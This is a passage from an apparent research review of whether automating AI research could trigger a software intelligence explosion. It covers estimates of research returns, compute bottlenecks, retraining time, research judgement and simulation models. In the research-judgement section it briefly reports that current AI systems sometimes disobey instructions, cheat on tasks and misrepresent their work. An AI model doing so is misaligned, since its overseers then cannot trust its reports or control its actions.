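| Researchers | Domain | Research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
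| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Publishing researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Publishing researchers | 1.6 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | Publishing researchers | 3.5 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Publishing researchers | 1.1 | |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Judgement based on several domains | | 1–4 |
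| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Publications | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Publications | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Publications | 1.2–1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Tadepalli | AI models | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the estimates share data, so they are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The computer-vision estimates probably all depend on one finding, that the compute needed to train an image classifier halves about every nine months. That finding is also one of Tadepalli's four measures. If it is wrong, several rows of the table are wrong in the same direction.

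The method also can't separate λ from β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields and gets a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill regard such values as unrealistic but hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent.

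### Comparison with other industries

These values are higher than estimates for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling the cumulative amount of research raises productivity by 25 per cent, and productivity doubles when cumulative research grows almost ninefold.

Computer hardware has an even higher r than software. In earlier work that Eth and Davidson cite, Davidson estimated about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both estimates may be too high, because factory experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper.

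This is consistent with the finding that each doubling of chip density came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only about 4.2 doublings of research effort, while density doubled roughly every two years over the same four decades or so, or about 21 times. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density. A high r does little to accelerate a feedback loop, though, if barely any of the output goes back into research, as was the case with chips.

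### Which way the errors push

The most serious problem is that AI companies were buying chips as fast as they were hiring. Counting only people therefore attributes to them some progress that came from running more experiments. Chan and colleagues expect this to make published values of r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Some of the best ideas also help much only when compute grows. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs.

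Ho and Whitfill tried counting compute as an input. They assumed compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and used OpenAI's annual compute spending, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. Together with staff growth, this raises the growth of research input to 1.15 log points a year. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points, r is about 0.96, roughly half the 1.89 they obtained from publications.

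The threshold for acceleration is higher still if the number of chips is fixed. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input and cannot grow, doubling AI labour raises total input by only 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. r must then exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, and no central estimate for AI is that high. This result depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which researchers disagree about.

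Growth in staff numbers can overstate or understate growth in research input. Language models rely heavily on techniques from other fields, including one from computer vision for training very deep networks. If research in those fields grew more slowly than research on language models, as Ho and Whitfill think it did in universities, true research input grew more slowly than measured input, and the estimate of r is too low. The estimate also depends heavily on which companies are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by about 23 per cent a year. Using that figure in Tadepalli's calculation, instead of staff growth at the leading companies, raises r from 1.07 to about 4.4. One argument for the broader figure is that many companies besides OpenAI contributed to the efficiency of open-weight models.

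Estimates of r depend on researchers' productivity as well as their number. If a rapidly growing field hires less productive people, headcount overstates the growth of effort, and r comes out too low. AI assistance has the opposite effect, because headcount then understates the growth of effort. If AI tools raise each researcher's output by 20 per cent a year, research input grows by 1.04 log points instead of 0.86, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.88. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research in the years covered. That assumption will be harder to defend in estimates that use data from 2026.

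Assuming steady growth causes a less obvious error. Suppose that research staff had long grown by 23 per cent a year, and then grew by 0.86 log points a year for three years after ChatGPT's release. Annual research would have risen 13-fold, but cumulative research, which includes all the earlier work, would have risen only about fourfold, or 0.46 log points a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.46 gives an r of 2. The simple calculation therefore gives too low an r after a recent hiring boom. The two growth rates also come from different periods, so either may be wrong for the other's period.

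Most estimates for AI measure training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently models run. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar the returns are for the two. The little evidence available suggests that both kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, which Eth and Davidson cite, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Tadepalli's figures for language models, 0.99 and 1.17, are also close.

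Using raw prices to measure running efficiency would make the estimate of r much too high. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark. Part of that fall comes from better chips and changes in pricing, and part comes from developers using more training compute to get the same performance from a smaller model, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed stock of chips.

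Estimates of r are probably too low because they omit some kinds of progress. Most cover only a model's initial training and leave out later training and harnesses. Eth and Davidson think that including these could as much as double r, and that including new abilities, not just the ability to do the same things with less compute, could plausibly double it again. They support the first adjustment with an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after initial training were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same gain as from better training algorithms. An adjustment of this size requires gains that recur every year, so a one-off improvement to a harness wouldn't justify it.

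Even a perfect measurement of r would describe only the past. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson accept this but see no reason to expect those limits just above the first systems that can do all AI research, since people are probably far from the most intelligent thing possible. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have checked the underlying law against growth of only a few per cent a year. The law implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, which is impossible because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Extrapolating a historical r is therefore likely to overestimate the progress that would follow a sudden large increase in AI labour.

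### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the evidence is clearly against self-sustaining acceleration. Using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". Naam argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI results, and that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Better AI may be one of the things they need to maintain it.

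All of this could be true whether r is above or below 1. A loop's strength is r multiplied by s, the percentage by which research input rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The strength is 1 at the threshold, so Naam's figure implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If r is 1.07, s is then only about 0.09 to 0.19, which is plausible while people still direct and do much of the research. But s would rise as AI took over more of the work, and the loop could then become several times stronger with no change in r.

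Naam also doubts that a fully autonomous loop would run away. With research fully automated and no shortage of compute, s is about 1, so r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2 for the loop to be as weak as Naam's figure implies. The only estimate above that is this low excludes every scale-dependent improvement. Someone who thinks scale-dependent progress would stop once companies stopped adding chips could reasonably accept that estimate. Otherwise, Naam's figure is better evidence about the loop as it works today.

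The claim about diminishing returns also depends on what a graph's axes measure. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by 10 points whenever software efficiency doubles. If r is 0.8, each doubling of cumulative research adds 8 points, and if r is 1.2, it adds 12. In both cases, each further gain of the same size requires doubling cumulative research again, so a curve of score against research flattens in the same way. We can't tell from such a curve whether the loop would accelerate or slow down unless we also know how many points a doubling of efficiency adds.

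We could estimate r from the slope of a graph of efficiency against cumulative research, with both on logarithmic scales. A graph of progress against time wouldn't give us r, because it leaves out the growth in staff and chips. That growth shows that AI companies have so far relied on outside inputs, and proponents of an explosion have not directly observed a loop that runs without them. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the question needs better data.

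### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical records and should now run experiments. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, changing one at a time. If most of the gain came from data that people wrote or checked, part of the apparent return to research would be due to an outside input. That would be weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion if AI systems could produce and filter the data themselves.

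Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. If teams of equal size made 59 per cent more progress with twice the compute, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute would be about two-thirds, the value that Ho and Whitfill had to guess from OpenAI's spending. If extra compute made little difference, a fixed supply of chips would be a much smaller obstacle than their calculation implies.

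Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether ideas found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, automated researchers could make progress with many small experiments. A full test would need enough compute to train a leading AI model, which only a few companies have. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because researchers would still have to put the results into a model of AI research that may be wrong.

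AI companies already have some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiment compute and inference compute for AI researchers. These figures, combined with regular measurements of efficiency, would greatly improve estimates of the denominator of r. They would also show how quickly AI labour is growing relative to human labour, which staff counts don't measure.

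### Could anyone estimate r for developer tooling?

There seems to be no published estimate of r for developer tooling. Estimating it would require a measured gain for each change, a record of the work that went into finding that change, and a way to express gains as efficiency, as the Stockfish project illustrates.

To estimate its returns to tooling effort, a software team would need to run each past version of its instructions, skills, scripts and tests on the same representative tasks, and record how much developer time and inference compute each version needed to reach the same success rate. The model and harness would have to stay the same across these runs, because otherwise the estimate would include improvements made by other developers. The team would also need a log of everything it had put into tooling, including the agents' work and the changes it rejected.

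Suppose a team has spent 100 hours on tooling and its developers need 40 minutes per task. After a total of 400 hours, they need 30. Efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.33, or 0.42 doublings, while cumulative input has doubled twice, so r is about 0.21. For r to exceed 1, the time per task would have to fall below 10 minutes.

A team that spends the same number of hours on tooling every month doubles its cumulative input between month 6 and month 12, and again by month 24. For r to stay above 1, in each of those periods its tooling would have to more than double what developers achieve with the same model.

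The available evidence suggests much smaller gains, though none of it measures r properly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' average gain in pull requests rose from 1.32-fold after three months of using AI to 1.41-fold after nine. If we treat months of use as a stand-in for cumulative tooling work, r is about 0.06. This estimate is very crude because nobody recorded how much tooling the developers built, and the models they used also changed. In the test of 35 Qwen Code releases with a fixed model, success did not significantly improve while token use nearly doubled. Measured by tasks solved per token, returns over that period were probably negative, although Qwen Code's developers may have been working on features that bug-fixing tasks don't measure.

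A team would also have to measure s to know whether its loop could sustain itself. It would time how long comparable tooling takes to build with the old tools and with the new ones, and record how much of the saved time goes into more tooling.

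## Compute, training time and judgement as limits on automated research

For an AI company, s also depends on inputs that AI labour can't supply. Testing a new training method usually means training models, which takes chips and time. If AI systems multiplied the company's research labour by 100 while its stock of chips stayed the same, research might go 35 times faster, four times faster or no faster. An r well above 1 may therefore not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

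### When extra labour stops helping

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and let K be experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. Research input R is then:

R = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is a kind of weighted average of compute and labour, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. As in Demirer and colleagues' model, σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other.

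When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Extra labour then always helps, though less than in proportion. With equal weights, each hundredfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research input. With σ near 0, extra labour adds almost nothing without more compute, just as extra drivers can't deliver more goods once every lorry has a driver.

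The table shows how many times research input rises when only labour grows and the weights are equal.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Increases on this scale are conceivable. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

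In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would lead to explosive growth. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is 1, r × (1 − γ) has to exceed 1. When γ, the weight on compute, is two-thirds, as assumed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r has to exceed 3, the threshold from the previous section. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, people could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

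A loop with σ below 1 can still accelerate for a while. If σ is 0.83 and the weights are equal, s starts at 0.5 and falls as labour grows relative to compute. If r is 3, progress speeds up until labour has grown 32-fold. By then s is one-third and research input is about four times its original level. Progress then slows, although research input is far below its ceiling of 32 times the original level.

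### Two estimates of σ for AI research

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more compute per researcher it should buy in response. If the relative price of compute halves, the cheapest way to do the same research uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is a sixfold increase if σ is 2.58, but only 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5.

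The first specification compares compute per researcher with relative prices, allowing for lasting differences between companies. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. If that run grows tenfold while research compute grows fivefold, the company can run only half as many such experiments. Under this assumption, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically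 indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The second estimate stayed near or below 0 when Whitfill and Wu changed the sample or the method. The first ranged from about 1.5 to 2.8, except when they counted better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, which lowered it to 0.89. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but values below 1 imply a ceiling. At 0.89, with equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research input only about 300-fold. The margin of error includes 1, so even the first specification doesn't clearly rule out a compute bottleneck.

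The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments per year, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when the number of staff changes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the one-third figure would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but both estimates of σ could be badly off if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

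Neither specification is clearly right. Adding the size of training runs to the first changes the result drastically, which shouldn't happen if that specification were complete. This is a reason to doubt the first specification, but it doesn't show that researchers need experiments near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

They suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Suppose that doubling both would double the rate of progress. With σ at 1 and equal weights, doubling either one alone would make progress 1.41 times as fast, and multiplying the two separate gains gives 2. With σ at 0.5, doubling either one alone would make progress only 1.33 times as fast, and multiplying the gains gives 1.78. If the product falls short of the gain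 from doubling both, that would be a sign that each input holds back the other. Managers would be guessing, but about AI research today, whereas Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI drew on evidence from other industries, noting that σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. At that value, with equal weights, even unlimited AI labour could make progress only about six times as fast.

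Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to compute bottlenecks in AI research. The data behind those estimates cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The data also reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

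Estimates covering longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson expects AI systems to reorganise in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding the best way to organise research also takes experiments.

Davidson considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate is an informed judgement based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour.

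Experiments that need less compute could remove the bottleneck. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, total research input also doubles, whatever the value of σ. This makes s = 1, so the threshold is again r = 1.

This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay informative as the best models improve. Suppose a company experiments at 1 per cent of the scale of its largest training run. After ten doublings of efficiency, it could run about 1,000 times as many of the same experiments, but each would be only 0.001 per cent of the scale of the largest run. If the company has to keep experimenting at 1 per cent, it can't run any more experiments with better software, because the size of each one must grow as fast as efficiency does. Chan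 and colleagues make the same point about Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

Davidson answers that over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is strong evidence against a σ near 0, because with such a σ progress would have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7, because a rapidly growing number of researchers could have made up for part of the loss. Experiments also kept getting bigger in absolute terms, which would be much harder with a fixed stock of chips.

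Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also treats whether results from small models carry over to large ones as a crux of the debate. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small training runs, but small experiments would understate the value of scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

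Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available training compute. Once models reached that level, they would stop improving until the company bought more chips, however good its automated researchers were. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have found mainly improvements that work at larger scales because they knew compute would keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have had more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale.

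A company can also get more from its chips by choosing better experiments and stopping failures early. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would make the same chips 20 times as productive. A company can make this gain only once, and only if its AI systems have good judgement.

Davidson expects compute to matter little early in an explosion and possibly a lot later. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, which counts better software as extra chips, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Such a wide range is reasonable because nobody has measured how well small experiments predict what happens in large models.

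### Training time

A better training method doesn't produce better AI systems for doing research until someone has trained a model with it, and training a leading model takes about three months. If that time were fixed, it would limit how often the loop could repeat. But when training efficiency doubles, a company can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

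Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of software progress. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. (If researchers duplicate no effort, this corresponds to an r of 1.25.) The company then uses a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so the whole loop runs twice as fast. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, or 20 per cent more. Retraining has a larger effect on a very fast explosion. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, with retraining it doubles only with every second one.

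This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as they automate research. Forethought also simulates a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. In one typical case, simulated capability becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it, or 10 months if training takes 30 days at the start. Forethought concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months if training still took about 100 days when the explosion began. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a similar trade-off between faster training and better models, and its broad conclusions are the same with or without it.

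Both analyses depend on training runs continuing to get shorter. After ten halvings, a 100-day run would take less than two and a half hours. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each depending on the one before, so a run must take some minimum time, though nobody knows how short that is. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such limits would slow progress.

Some improvements don't require full retraining. Companies can improve an existing model with further training or make it cheaper to run. Changes to a harness take effect immediately, so AIDE² could find seven improvements in eight days. Training time therefore seems more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one, unless most of the important improvements require a new model.

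### Research judgement

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which experiments to run and which results to believe. Taste matters more when chips are scarce, because each poorly chosen experiment takes chips away from a better one. A huge number of AI researchers with poor taste would mostly add to the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

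Current AI systems still need people to step in. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar weakness in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. The models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Debugging depends more on judgement, because a researcher has to decide which of many possible causes to check first. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Trehan and Chopra (2026) that found weaknesses in both AI systems' taste and how they carried out research. If models also rated their own output above better work by people, a loop in which they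 judged each other's research could keep the wrong results. Benchmarks may not reveal such problems, since Chan and colleagues note that success on them doesn't always make real work more productive.

A made-up example shows how a gap in taste might waste compute. Suppose that research ideas come in pairs, that one idea in each pair is worth testing, and that the company has enough chips to test only one. If people pick the right idea 80 per cent of the time and AI systems 60 per cent, the company would test a third more good ideas with the same chips if people chose. It could avoid the loss by having people choose, as long as the number of choices stayed manageable. It would need a large test to measure the gap, because a score of 60 per cent on 100 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing.

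Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared decisions made by people and Claude models during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which AI-written research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, although a high rating doesn't show that an idea would work.

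These results may be compatible with the weaknesses in taste. Choosing a project's next step or predicting an experiment's result is a narrow task, and someone can check the answer later, whereas judging a whole research programme means predicting whether the work will matter, which is much harder to check. AI systems may therefore take over smaller research decisions well before they can set the direction of research.

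If AI produces ideas faster than chips can test them, choosing which ideas to test will also become a larger part of the work. A company with 100 ideas a month and enough chips to test 50 has to leave half untested. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000 and the number of chips stays the same, the company has to leave 95% untested.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert draws on several of these limits to argue that friction will keep the gains from compounding.

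One limit is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, where a gain on one task can easily harm others. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one measure. Lambert also expects that adding agents will lead to more repeated work, and cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder as science gets closer to understanding intelligence.

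In Jones's law, repetition lowers λ, the complexity brake raises β, and the narrow range of tasks agents can do lowers s. Each of these weakens the loop, but whether progress accelerates depends on their combined size. For example, with an r of 1.5 and an s of 0.8, the strength of the loop is 1.2, so progress would still accelerate. Lambert describes these frictions but doesn't estimate their size.

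Narrow skills may be enough to sustain the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, efficiency can accelerate as long as AI keeps getting better at finding more efficient algorithms, even if it doesn't improve at anything else. AI research suits this loop because agents can often make a change, run it and measure the result. A company could use the extra efficiency to run more AI researchers, and some of their discoveries might also help with the less measurable parts of the work. Frictions that are large today could also shrink as AI takes over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome the bottlenecks from tasks that remain hard to automate.

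This answer fails if narrow improvements run out, or if further progress depends on a component that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for this reason. Lambert emphasises the ability to combine many ideas in one model, which could be such a component. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

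Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify a measure of progress. A score can rise linearly while efficiency grows exponentially, as with chess ratings, so Lambert and someone who expects compounding gains could both cite the same models as evidence.

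## Models of a software-only intelligence explosion

Building a formal model of AI progress requires choosing a measure of progress and putting a number on each friction, which makes the assumptions driving the forecast easier to see. Several researchers have modelled a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code make AI progress accelerate by itself while the stock of chips stays fixed. Some of these models start when AI takes over all AI research. Others have AI take over gradually, as it is doing now, and in those models an explosion requires an additional condition.

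### When AI does all the research

Chan and colleagues do the simplest version of the calculation, assuming that AI does all the research, that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, and that nothing else slows progress. Under these assumptions, progress reaches ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also allow for a fixed stock of chips and a limit to how good software can get. Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The result depends mainly on how much faster software improves at first, whether the pace then rises or falls, and how far software is from its limits.

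With the same chips, 900 times the labour would speed up progress by less than 900 times. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times as fast as it has been recently, with a median of 8. In one survey they draw on, five AI researchers gave an average estimate of 5 times for how much labour on this scale would speed up AI progress as a whole. That implies about 10 times for software if software accounts for half of recent progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, gives 21 times by one method. Another of its methods gives 5 times for AI that matches the best programmers and 417 times for AI that matches the best researchers.

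After the initial jump, the pace depends on r. Davidson and Houlden vary r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and r exceeds 1 in about 60 per cent of cases. Their r already accounts for the fixed stock of chips. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, so their r corresponds to r × (1 − γ) in the previous section, and the threshold is again 1. They also adjust their r to account for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

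The limit on software efficiency is the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. About four orders of magnitude would make training as efficient as human learning. The rest is a guess about how far AI could surpass people, which they call "a massive remaining uncertainty".

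In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends. Progress slows once r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens only a sixth of the way to the limit, and if it starts at 3.6, more than two-thirds of the way.

### What drives the simulation's results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn values. They measured the results in years of recent AI progress from both compute and software. For scale, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were released three years apart. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, achieving three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

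The last column of the table is a check on their results. It shows how often the initial speed-up alone would be enough if the pace stayed constant afterwards and software had no limit.

| Progress | Time | Share of simulations | Share with the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | about 20% | 17% |
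| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | about 10% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns. Acceleration helps in some simulations, but in others progress slows or reaches the limit, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In about half the simulations, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so no amount of acceleration could produce ten years' worth. The four-month results depend much more on acceleration.

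A burst of progress can therefore be very large even if the loop doesn't sustain its own acceleration. Suppose the initial speed-up is 8 and the limits are too far away to matter. If 900 times the labour makes progress 8 times as fast, each doubling of labour makes it about 1.24 times as fast. Six years of software progress would then take about six months at r = 1.2, nine months at r = 1 and a year and a half at r = 0.8. In the last case progress slows throughout but still averages about four times its speed before AI took over.

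Over the first year, the initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as r, but the evidence for it is mostly researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has seen. The assumed speed-up also requires that labour can replace compute fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, with equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace, and a doubling is the bottom of the assumed range.

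Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork strongly influences their results and that nobody should trust the exact numbers. They broadly conclude that AI progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace for a year and might average more than 10 times, but won't reach 30 times without a new approach to AI. They consider it conservative to hold the stock of chips fixed, since a company would probably keep buying more. But they also assume that the company never pauses to check that its AI systems are safe or to let its staff catch up.

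### When AI does a growing share

Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual transition from today's AI to full automation and reached the same broad conclusion. Tadepalli instead asks whether AI is taking over research quickly enough for progress to accelerate while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. H is the share of tasks that only people can do, and L is the number of human researchers. X is the AI workforce, measured in researcher-equivalents. It equals the amount of inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models) multiplied by the AI labour that each unit supplies. L and the amount of inference compute stay fixed, so X can grow only if each unit of compute supplies more AI labour.

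Extra work on one research task can only partly make up for neglecting another, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. (In the previous section, σ was the elasticity between labour and experiment compute.) The company divides its people and AI systems among the tasks as productively as possible.

Suppose that AI labour is unlimited. The company then assigns all its people to the tasks AI can't do, and they set a ceiling on research input, R:

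R ≤ L / H^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is L/H². Halving H raises it fourfold because people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, and those tasks make up a smaller share of the total.

A different ceiling applies however many tasks AI can do. Research input can't exceed the total workforce:

R ≤ L + X

Moving workers to different tasks doesn't create more workers. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a made-up company with 1,000 researchers and σ = 0.5.

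| Situation | AI workforce | Tasks only people can do | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| AI labour per unit of compute rises 100-fold | 100,000 | 50% | 3,960 |
| AI learns to do almost every task | 1,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Both changes happen | 100,000 | 1% | 101,000 |

Expanding the AI workforce a hundredfold less than doubles research input, because people still do half the tasks at their old speed. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving tasks hold back everything else. Teaching AI almost every task without expanding the AI workforce achieves nothing, because the same small workforce has to cover twice as many tasks and people would have to go back to helping with them. Making both changes raises research input about fiftyfold.

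For acceleration to last, both ceilings must keep rising fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli assumes that H shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) as AI technology, A, improves, and that X grows in proportion to A^η. In Jones's law, the growth rate of A varies as R^λ · A^(−β). Putting each ceiling in place of R gives the fastest growth that it allows once A is large:

- With unlimited AI labour, growth varies as A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β).
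- With AI able to do almost every task, growth varies as A^(λη − β).

If either exponent is negative, that ceiling eventually slows growth, however fast the other one rises. An explosion therefore requires both of the following:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
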